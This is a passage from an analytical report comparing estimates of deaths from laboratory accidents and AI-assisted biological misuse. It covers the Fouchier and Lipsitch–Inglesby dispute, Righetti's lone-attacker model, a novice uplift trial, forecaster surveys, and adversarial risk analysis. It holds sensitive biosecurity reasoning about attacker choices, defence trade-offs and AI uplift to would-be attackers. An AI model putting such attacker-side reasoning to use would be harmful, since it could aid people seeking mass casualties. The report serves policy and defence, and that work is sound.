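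In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. They wrote that its starting point was statistically wrong, because seeing no infections in a given period does not mean that the rate is less than one per period. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is three per period. Over 2,044 laboratory-years, that gives an upper limit of 0.15 per cent for viruses, not far below the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier had set out to replace. Even this limit is too low, because the 2,044 years include laboratories that did not work with viruses.

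They also called Fouchier's factor of 10 for better equipment and his factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They calculated from clinical data that vaccines and drugs together might reduce infectiousness through lower virus shedding by a factor of 5 to 8, rather than the 100 he used, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. Because many workers in the historical record had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, his reductions for these measures partly double-counted their protection.

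Their most damaging objection is that some accidents bypass several safeguards at once. In three incidents that had recently become public, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had moved dangerous material out of a level 3 laboratory, believing it was harmless. The people who received it had no reason to wear protective equipment, take drugs or go into quarantine. Fouchier assumed that each measure would keep working when the others failed, because he multiplied his reductions together. If just one infection in 1,000 happened where nobody expected it, and the take-off probability for those infections was 5 per cent, the lowest published figure, they alone would give an average take-off probability of 0.005 per cent. That is already above the top of Fouchier's range.

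Lipsitch and Inglesby also saw a conflict between Fouchier's risk estimate and the purpose of his research. Scientists had justified the ferret experiments by saying that a virus able to spread among ferrets might also spread among people. If Fouchier now thought this unlikely, Lipsitch and Inglesby argued, the experiments were less dangerous but also less useful for predicting pandemics. Fouchier had already answered in his first letter that an animal model can be useful for basic questions even if researchers must check each result before applying it to humans.

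### Klotz's reply

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, took a different approach. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, thought the infection rate of one in a million much too low but showed what would follow if it were right. He also wanted to count all laboratories doing this research. If each has a chance p of an infection that reaches the community in a given year, the chance of at least one such infection from n laboratories in y years is

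E = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × y)

For 30 laboratories over ten years, the rate from the US register gives a 45 per cent chance of at least one infection. A rate ten times lower gives 5.8 per cent, and Fouchier's rate gives 0.03 per cent. Klotz then assumed a 10 per cent take-off probability and a pandemic that infected a fifth of the world and killed a tenth of those infected, 140 million deaths in all. Even with Fouchier's infection rate, he calculated 4,200 expected deaths over the decade, or 14 per laboratory-year. He pointed out that no ethics board for human-subjects research would approve a project with 14 potential deaths a year.

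In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) answered that only a little more than a handful of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous safety practices. That objection affects the worldwide total but not the figure of 14, because Klotz had multiplied by 30 laboratories and then divided by 30 again. Fouchier also objected that Klotz had given no reason for rejecting Fouchier's much lower take-off probability, and that no recorded influenza pandemic had been as bad as the one Klotz imagined. Both of these objections affect the figure of 14. Replacing Klotz's take-off probability of 10 per cent with the top of Fouchier's range reduces the 14 deaths to about 0.004.

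| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Klotz, with Fouchier's infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Take-off probability | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 10% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 20 million to 1.6 billion | no figure | 140 million |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 to 1.6 million | no figure | 14 |

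Fouchier conceded that his factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines did not exist for some of the viruses laboratories were studying, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He kept his take-off estimate, which is the weakest part of his case. It may be right for infections his staff notice at once, but the average has to include infections they miss. His infection rate is easier to defend, since a laboratory with airtight cabinets is probably safer than an average one, though nobody knows by how much.

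Fouchier wrote that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. That record does not rule out an infection rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. If ten laboratories had worked for all ten years at that rate, there would still have been an 82 per cent chance of no infections.

If anything, later data raised the infection rate. In *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, Klotz extended the count of select agent reports to 2003–2017 and looked for infections that laboratories had at first failed to detect or report. He found 10 clear and 4 possible cases in 4,067 facility-years, a rate of 0.25 to 0.34 per cent. Incident reports to the National Institutes of Health gave a rate five to ten times higher, 1.6 to 2.8 per cent, and Klotz could not explain the gap. From publications, he counted at least 14 facilities that had done the research he was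 most worried about, fewer than his earlier 30 but more than Fouchier's handful. This time he put expected deaths per laboratory-year at 109 if the virus were about as lethal as seasonal influenza, and 8,700 if it were about as lethal as the 1918 virus.

Klotz's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017) gives a figure between those of the two camps. Using inputs taken largely from the government's own risk analysis, Klotz found a probability of 1.8 in 100,000 that ten laboratories would start a pandemic in ten years. That is 0.18 in a million per laboratory-year, at least 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and about 6,000 times higher than the top of Fouchier's. With the corrected death tolls, it would mean roughly 4 to 290 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Published inputs therefore support accident figures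 from a small fraction of one death to more than a million, so an analyst entering an accident figure in a ledger should give a range and state the take-off probability behind it.

### What AI changes

Most of these estimates are about a decade old, and none accounts for AI. In August 2026 GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argued that policymakers had concentrated on misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. It reasoned that AI is likely to make biological work faster and more plentiful, and to bring in more people who attempt ambitious experiments. GovAI expects most of this work to be beneficial and regards accidents as frequent but usually minor. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse*, published in October 2026, also describes accidental releases as an already serious vulnerability at a time when AI is expanding what researchers can do.

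AI could change the number of laboratory-years, the infection rate, the take-off probability and the death toll in the earlier formula. More laboratories should mean proportionately more infections, but AI may also change how much work each laboratory does in a year. If software plans experiments around the clock and robots run them, one laboratory-year may contain ten times as many experiments but fewer hours of human exposure. A rate per laboratory-year could then be too low, and a rate per working hour would leave out accidents that happen when nobody is in the room.

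Less experienced laboratories could cause a disproportionate share of infections. Suppose 100 established laboratories each have an infection rate of 0.2 per cent a year, or 0.2 infections a year between them. If AI helped 20 newcomers start similar work and their rate was 1 per cent, they would add another 0.2, doubling infections while raising laboratory-years by only a fifth. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for newcomers. To address this problem, GovAI wants developers to require biosafety certificates or assurances from users of AI models with high-risk biological abilities. It also wants insurers, funders and investors to check safety standards before they back a project.

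Automation could reduce accidents, because people cause most of them. Klotz attributed 67 or 79 per cent of incidents to human error, depending on the data source. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, 69 per cent of 309 laboratory infections and escapes reported between 2000 and 2021 involved procedural errors by staff. If machines removed every human error and introduced no new ones, and if errors cause the same share of infections as of incidents, the infection rate would fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths. A threefold to fivefold increase in work would cancel that reduction.

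Machines will introduce some errors of their own. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and interpreted some results, and they had to step in after a few equipment failures. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals, so these failures did not expose anyone to a pathogen. Turner also points out that users of an automated laboratory need less practical skill, which could mean they don't recognise when an experiment has gone wrong.

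The AI's own behavior is a further uncertainty. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, note that safeguards are hard to set up without knowing how some AI systems will act. GovAI proposes physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which experiments must halt until someone has reviewed them. Physical barriers work the same way whether a person, a robot or software made the mistake.

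Unfamiliar designs mainly affect the second half of the calculation. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research on AI-designed viruses is moving faster than its regulation. Fouchier could count on vaccines and drugs because his viruses had known relatives, and he tested whether the drugs worked against them. A new design may have no vaccine, and doctors may take longer to recognise the disease. In the simulation by Merler and colleagues, the speed and completeness of detection were among the strongest influences on whether containment succeeded. But many new designs may infect nobody. AI could therefore widen the range of possible death tolls without making the typical accident worse.

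None of the accident estimates above quantifies AI's effect, and in the summary of its findings GovAI says only that AI "may raise the aggregate risk of accidents". Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, so it has to be listed as "not estimated", without a plus or minus sign. GovAI also proposes a central registry of AI-related incidents and near misses, which could eventually be used to calculate an infection rate if someone also counts the laboratories, hours and experiments in which nothing went wrong.

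## Estimating deaths from AI-assisted misuse

No known terrorist attack has started an epidemic, so misuse estimates can't start from a count of past cases, as accident estimates do with infections among laboratory workers. Righetti therefore modeled lone attackers by dividing such an attack into steps, estimating each one separately and multiplying the results.

### Six numbers in a chain

The model can be written as one line:

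expected deaths per year = people × capable × not stopped × willing × take-off probability × deaths in an epidemic

"People" are those of working age with enough money to make an attempt. Righetti puts them in three groups: biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training; graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics; and everyone else. The capable are the share of each group who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. "Not stopped" is the share of these capable people who would succeed in the outside world, where practical mistakes or the police could stop them. The willing are those who would spend at least a month on such a project in a given year. An attack takes off if it kills at least 10,000 people, so the model counts smaller attacks as zero.

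Righetti compares a baseline with a hypothetical future in which AI is a good coach. In that future, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. AI also helps people write attack plans that a panel of expert judges rates as satisfactory. The scenario assumes nobody has added new safeguards in response.

| | Laboratory biologists | Science graduates | Others |
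|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Capable, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Capable, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Not stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Willing per year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Willing per year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Chance of an attack per year, baseline | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
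| Chance of an attack per year, with AI | 1.2% | 4.4% | 1.3% |

The last two rows are the products of Righetti's central values. Each year, the three groups together have about a 0.9 per cent chance of carrying out an attack at baseline and a 6.9 per cent chance with AI. With his take-off probability of 20 per cent, the chance of an epidemic is about 0.17 per cent a year at baseline and 1.4 per cent with AI. His published figures are a little lower, 0.15 and 1.05 per cent, because he gave every number a range and reported the middle of 100,000 simulated results.

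He puts deaths in an epidemic at about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The published results, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, are these:

| | Chance of an epidemic per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Righetti, with AI | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
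| Reviewers, with AI | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Righetti calls the death figures expected deaths, but they are medians of the simulated results, and the means would be higher.

In this scenario, AI changes which group poses the most risk, as well as how many people are dangerous. At baseline, the 150,000 biologists account for about 70 per cent of the chance of an attack, although they make up less than 0.1 per cent of the people in the model. With AI, science graduates account for more than 60 per cent of that chance. The number of people who could make a virus and get away with it rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less inclined to try.

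Estimated deaths also rise more when capability and willingness increase together. Righetti's estimate stayed below 10,000 deaths a year when he raised only the capable share of science graduates, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness, to one in a million. Raising both took it above 100,000. He thinks it plausible that people would be more willing to try something that had become easier, so he doubles willingness for two of the groups in his AI scenario.

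In a further scenario, AI or another technology also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, mainly because Righetti assumes that each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

### How good the numbers are

The number of people is the best-supported input. Righetti estimated it by scaling US records of degrees and household wealth up to the world. To estimate what share of these people would be capable, he interviewed experts, who disagreed widely. Some thought that even a trained biologist would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. An earlier study he cites put the chance of success at 0 to 5 per cent for novices and 55 to 75 per cent for highly skilled people.

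The capable share also depends on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti concluded from past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters that roughly half of them give up each time the work takes twice as long. At that rate, about a third of those who put in one month would continue for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. Most novices who could succeed today would need at least six months, so AI would have to speed up their learning a great deal to make many more novices dangerous.

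Righetti used comparable crimes to estimate the share of attackers who would not be stopped. In one database, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents obtained them, or 21 per cent. He adjusted such figures upwards because people who had already managed the laboratory work would probably be more competent than the average terrorist. This avoids treating linked steps as independent, the mistake that Lipsitch and Inglesby found in Fouchier's calculation. Righetti's figure for science graduates is 26, 33 or 50 per cent in different parts of his report, but the choice makes little difference compared with the other uncertainties. His summary table labels this figure as the share "caught or stopped", but his calculation treats it as the share who get through, and only that reading fits his view that trained biologists would find the obstacles easier to overcome.

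Willingness is much harder to estimate, even assuming that a decision to attack can have a probability. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years in which science graduates might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to, or about 0.01 per million people per year. He also used plots to assassinate US presidents as a rough guide, which gave a rate about ten times higher. Some experts he surveyed gave figures as high as 100 per million for trained biologists, which he treated as an upper limit.

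Missing records make the problem worse. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use ricin, at least 30 times the public rate. Unlike US laboratories that hold select agents, state and local police have no duty to report an ideologically motivated plot that they stop on their own.

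The take-off probability is the product of three probabilities, 40, 50 and 80 per cent, which gives 16 per cent before rounding. Righetti withheld some of his reasoning because it was sensitive, so outsiders cannot fully check it. His range of 10 to 40 per cent lies inside the 5 to 60 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for accidents. Like them, he based his estimate of the death toll on natural epidemics. The two methods therefore differ almost entirely in how they estimate the frequency of initial infections.

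### The reviewers

Righetti asked 11 people to check his work: six experts in biology, terrorism or risk, and five superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. He asked each to spend about five hours giving their own range for every number. They could then give a final estimate that differed from the calculated result. Their median estimate with AI was 8,000 deaths a year, compared with his 14,000.

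The six experts alone differ more from Righetti on how many deaths AI would add. Their medians were 5,000 deaths a year at baseline and 7,000 with AI, an increase of 2,000, while his estimate rose by 12,000. They thought AI would make 350,000 people capable, compared with his 981,000, and they started from a higher baseline. The similar totals therefore don't show agreement on the deaths AI would add.

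The reviewers were also not independent, because they read a draft with Righetti's own estimates before giving theirs, which probably drew their answers towards his. Some reviewers still gave 90 per cent ranges for the same number that did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew from one step of the estimate to the next. A typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

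### What the model leaves out

The model excludes states, groups of more than five people, non-transmissible agents and accidents. It would not count an attack by Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five members working on weapons, or any anthrax attack. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed now, so AI could make the largest difference to them. He calls his result a lower bound on the biological danger from AI that reaches the same thresholds.

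Some of the omissions could be large. He cited a 1993 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that an aerial anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. He thought only better-resourced groups could do this, and other attacks with non-transmissible agents have killed few people. But treating his 2,000 deaths as the total for present misuse would leave out the groups and governments most able to carry out an attack. His estimate of the deaths added by AI is less affected, if AI adds less to what capable states can already do.

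The model also counts no deaths from failed attempts, even if they cause accidents, and the laboratory estimates exclude such accidents too. If Righetti's rates of willingness apply equally to people who lack the skill, two to three people a year worldwide begin such a project, and nearly all of them fail. In his AI scenario, the number who begin rises to about five.

### A test of the capability number

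Righetti defined his AI scenario by the result of a trial that nobody had yet run. He was later a senior author of a large, similar trial, the randomised study of novices that Chan and colleagues reviewed. In that study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

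Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is far from the rise of 10 percentage points in Righetti's scenario, and it is the best evidence that language models had not reached his threshold by mid-2025. It is weaker evidence that they were far below it, because few people in either group succeeded. For the core tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could have been between about 1.6 and 17 per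 cent, and the top of that range is just over 10 points above the rate without AI.

The trial's percentages also need adjusting before they can go into the model. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials, and 84 per cent of the participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, whereas Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers who had put in one month would give up by the end of the second. But the trial lasted eight weeks, less than the three months in his threshold, and some participants might have succeeded with more time. The result is also best recorded as an estimate for mid-2025, not as a lasting property of AI.

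### A survey that may already combine the two pathways

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of an epidemic directly, rather than through a chain of estimates. In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading general forecasters for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

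In the survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and made their safeguards hard to bypass, and if suppliers of synthetic genetic material had to check their customers and orders. On these forecasts, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added, but nobody has measured their effect.

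Whether the 0.3 per cent includes accidental releases depends on the meaning of "human-caused". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a short summary of the survey, does not define the term. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, covers the institute's later survey about the novice trial, and a footnote states that "human-caused" there includes both accidental and intentional releases. That survey also asked about 2028 and at least 100,000 deaths, but it counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well. Its median was also 0.3 per cent.

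The later figure therefore already covers both pathways, and the 2025 figure probably does too, if the institute used the same words to mean the same thing. Adding a separate estimate of laboratory accidents to either figure would count accidents twice. The overlap could be large. If all 14 of the facilities that Klotz counted were active in the same year, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would imply a 0.14 to 1.4 per cent chance that an accident would start a pandemic. That range runs from half of the forecasters' total to several times that total. With Fouchier's figures, accidents would add almost nothing. The survey does not show which accident rates the forecasters had in mind.

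A combined total also responds less to AI than an estimate of misuse alone does. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to imagine a repeat of the novice trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold gain in novices' success roughly doubled it. This may be partly because helping novices doesn't change the risk of accidents in established laboratories or attacks by states. Another possible reason comes from Righetti's numbers. In his baseline, the chance of an attack rises by a factor of 2.2 if the capable share rises fivefold among science graduates and others but stays the same among trained biologists.

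The forecasters' past errors are some reason for caution about all these percentages. Before they saw the results of the real trial, their median prediction was that 27 per cent of novices with language models would complete the core laboratory tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists among them predicted 40 per cent and the superforecasters 16 per cent. The forecasters had also underestimated AI on the virology test, which it mastered years earlier than they expected.

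Learning the result changed their estimates of danger only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their risk forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The first-round median was also far below 1.5 per cent, although AI had by then passed the test that earlier experts had expected to bring the risk to that level. This suggests that a forecast about an imagined AI result is a poor substitute for asking again once the result is known. It does not prove that the earlier experts would have changed their minds, because this was a different panel.

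Neither survey estimates the number of deaths. A 0.3 per cent annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.5 per cent means at least 1,500, but the average epidemic above the threshold could kill many times more people than the 100,000 minimum. The percentages cover more actors than Righetti's model but only larger epidemics, so neither of these similar sets of estimates can be used to confirm the other.

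### Danger that remains after the work stops

All these estimates are for a single year, but misuse risk, unlike accident risk, builds up over time. This year's attackers can use everything scientists have published and every AI model developers have released so far. A pause in research would therefore prevent accidents but leave would-be attackers with the existing papers and models.

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can add safeguards, block users or withdraw the model. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), anyone can keep a copy and run it privately, and the company can no longer withdraw it. The most effective package of safeguards in the 2025 survey assumed that the leading models' weights would stay private. Publishing them would permanently rule out that part of the package, though checks on orders of genetic material would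 still work.

To compare a released model with a laboratory-year, an analyst has to add up its effects over several years. If the model adds a expected deaths in the first year, and a share s of the danger remains from each year to the next, the total over n years is

a × (1 − sⁿ) ÷ (1 − s)

A hypothetical model adds 1,000 expected deaths in its first year. If better defences then reduce the danger by a fifth every year, s is 0.8, and the total over ten years is about 4,500. If defences don't improve, the total is 10,000. If a company offered the same model only on its own computers and withdrew it after a year, the total would be about 1,000.

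The sum should stop once the danger would have existed anyway, because the AI increment includes only the deaths that a capability adds. If a competitor would have published an equally capable model two years later, the first release adds only two years of danger, or 1,800 deaths in the example. The same applies to a scientific paper that another group was about to publish. Counting this way can make each release look fairly harmless even while the total danger from all of them grows.

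People keep what they have learned from a model after it is withdrawn. Righetti's estimate of the number of trained biologists assumes that their skills lose between 0.5 and 5 per cent of their relevance a year. At the faster rate, half of that relevance would remain after about 14 years. If skills learned from an AI coach last as long, withdrawing a dangerous model would stop new people from learning from it, but the number of capable people would fall only slowly.

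## Can an attacker's choice be given a probability?

Every estimate of deaths from misuse needs a number for how often people decide to attack. Righetti treats it as a yearly rate, much as Lipsitch and Inglesby treat laboratory infections. Some risk analysts think this is a mistake because attacks, unlike laboratory accidents, are deliberate, and an attacker can study the defences before deciding what to do.

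The dispute arose from a computer model that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced in 2006 to assess the risk from deliberate release of 28 biological agents. Its method came from nuclear reactor safety, where engineers draw a tree of the events that could lead to an accident and give each branch a probability. The DHS tree had 17 stages. At some stages the authorities might interrupt the plot, and at others the terrorists made a choice, such as which target to attack or which agent to use. The model treated both kinds of stage the same way, using probabilities supplied by experts.

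A National Research Council committee reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and recommended that nobody base decisions on it until DHS had corrected it. The committee's main complaint was that the probability of an intelligent adversary's decision "should be an output of analysis, not an input". If scientists discovered that an agent was much more effective than they had thought, terrorists might well become more interested in it, but the model's probability that they would choose it would stay the same.

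The National Research Council committee also found errors in the mathematics. In the committee's example of repeated attacks, the DHS formula gave an average of 1.25 attacks when the right answer was 10. The committee expected every probability in the tree to change after a first attack, so it wanted DHS to drop repeated attacks from the model.

DHS had also scaled its results so that the risks of all the agents added up to 1, without disclosing the scaling factor. The committee pointed out that the results would have been the same if every agent had caused a third as many deaths. Figures scaled this way can rank agents, but they can't be added to expected deaths from accidents.

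### An attacker who adapts

The committee's objection is based on how attackers choose among several ways of doing harm. They prefer plans that are likely to work, so their choice depends on the defences. It also depends on what they know, which may be more than the defender knows. If this is true, an attack probability that an analyst fixes in advance can misstate the risk, especially after the defences change.

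Suppose an attack is certain and the attacker has two options, one that would kill 1,000 people and one that would kill 900. An analyst who thinks the two equally likely calculates 950 expected deaths. The government then blocks the 1,000-death option. If an attacker who would have chosen it gives up instead, expected deaths fall from 950 to 450. But an attacker who always takes the deadliest option available would have killed 1,000 people before the block and will kill 900 after it.

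For the same money, the government could have reduced the deaths from both options by a fifth. Expected deaths under each policy depend on how the attacker behaves:

| Attacker's behavior | No new defence | Block the 1,000-death option | Cut deaths from both by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random, gives up if blocked | 950 | 450 | 760 |
| Picks at random, switches if blocked | 950 | 900 | 760 |
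| Always takes the worst option left | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

Before the government acts, the estimate is 950 or 1,000, so the attacker's behavior makes little difference to it. But that behavior greatly affects how many lives the block saves: 500 in the first row, 50 in the second and 100 in the third. An analyst who assumed that blocked attackers give up would recommend the block, although the broader measure saves more lives if they don't give up. A fixed probability can therefore give a reasonable estimate of today's danger and still lead to the wrong policy.

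Risk models of biological AI often hold the attacker's choices fixed. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, divided an attack into five steps and multiplied their chances of success. Walsh estimated those chances using scores from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote answers about each step, half with the internet alone and half with a chatbot as well. Assuming that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, Walsh calculated 500 expected deaths per scenario without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. These figures only illustrate the method, because writing a plan is different from carrying it out and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

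Walsh recognized that the numbers would change. Policies such as screening synthetic DNA orders change the chance that an attack succeeds, and the public's behavior changes the number of deaths. The factors also affect one another. An attacker who chooses a more dangerous agent may have more trouble getting it, and a more severe or unusual disease may bring a stronger public health response. An analyst who raises the death toll without changing the probability is assuming that the more dangerous agent is no harder to get.

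### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that keeping the risk assessment secret would not solve the problem. They imagine an attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of working and plan B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths it would cause if it worked to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000.

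Plan B looks better for the attacker, so a conventional analyst predicts plan B and puts all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work. If it would, which has a 60 per cent chance, he uses it. Otherwise he turns to plan A. Heavy protection against plan B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both plans saves 576,000.

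Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who can investigate both plans, and who uses plan A if both would work. Their inputs give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | Protect heavily against plan B | Protect lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more than the defender knows | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether plan B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

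If the defender does not know which row is true, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. That defence is light protection against both plans, which gives 144,000 expected deaths at worst, compared with 342,000. However, it doubles expected deaths if the attacker knows no more than the defender.

One of Brown and Cox's conclusions does not hold for expected deaths. They write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because he then gives up if neither would work. This attacker strikes 72 per cent of the time instead of always, but all of his attacks succeed, compared with 60 per cent of an uninformed attacker's. Without any defences, he therefore causes 720,000 expected deaths instead of 600,000. In the formula of Anterola and colleagues, the number of attempts falls while the harm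 rises. An AI system that talked people out of hopeless plans could also reduce attempts while increasing expected deaths, and would look like an improvement to anyone counting only attempts.

Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. If they pool attackers of different skill, they can make the less effective method look more dangerous. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, well-trained attackers succeeded 50 per cent of the time with one method and 91 per cent with a second, while other attackers succeeded 5 per cent of the time with the first and 10 per cent with the second. But well-trained attackers made most of the attempts with the first method and almost none with the second, so the overall success rates were 46 per cent for the first and 11 per cent for the second. A defender who relied on the overall rates would concentrate on the first method, and if that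 pushed attackers to the second, each group's success rate would roughly double. Righetti's separate estimates for biologists, science graduates and others give some protection against this mistake.

Publishing an estimate can also change what it is meant to predict. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who reads the ranking. If he avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, he will always choose the third, and the ranking will be wrong. If he instead trusts the experts and picks whatever they rank first, even a random ranking will come true.

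### The case for using probabilities anyway

Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended the conventional method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the person assigning it knows. An analyst can estimate the probability of an attack given today's defences and the terrorists' present motives, then revise the estimate when the defences change. They saw no fundamental difference between this and assessing the risk from an earthquake or a reactor.

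Ezell and von Winterfeldt had made the same case in a 2008 note for DHS, which had also asked them to poll seven prominent risk analysts. Five of them, including Kaplan's co-author John Garrick, agreed that probabilities and event trees were useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two wanted to keep probabilities but add other methods. The poll does not settle the dispute, because the experts were judging the method in general and not all of them knew the 2006 model.

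The DHS note also concedes that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part to assess. Ezell and von Winterfeldt thought experts would find it easier to compare two kinds of attack than to give the probability of either. Such comparisons help a government rank threats, but calculating expected deaths requires the absolute probability of each kind of attack.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. They added that experts had done slightly worse than random guessing in studies of political forecasting. But their own example partly answers this objection, because the defender can work out a 60 per cent chance of plan B and 40 per cent of plan A without knowing what the attacker will discover about plan B. The mistake was to predict the attacker's best choice from the defender's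 information, and Brown and Cox accept that a defender can model what the attacker may learn.

The National Research Council committee wanted the choice of attack to be a result of the calculation, and proposed three ways to do this. One was a decision tree in which the terrorists choose the most damaging branch, and another came from game theory. In the third, which Brown helped to develop, the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack still possible, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought.

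Such a model is better at comparing defences than at estimating expected deaths. It assumes the attacker makes the most damaging choice, so it overestimates deaths if the attacker has other aims or makes mistakes. The committee also recommended removing the stage of the DHS model that estimated how often terrorists would start an attack. Without that frequency, an analyst can calculate deaths per attack but not expected deaths per year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a related criticism that the government's own assessment gave no indication of how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other diseases or other kinds of terrorism.

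The assumption that attackers want as many deaths as possible is open to doubt. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critique of common beliefs about the threat, says that policymakers focus on mass-casualty attacks despite a lack of analysis of who might carry them out. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* similarly faults many assessments for focusing on narrow technical details at the expense of the social factors that affect terrorist threats.

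Adversarial risk analysis deals with some of this doubt. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume common knowledge between attacker and defender. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, then works out what each possible attacker would do.

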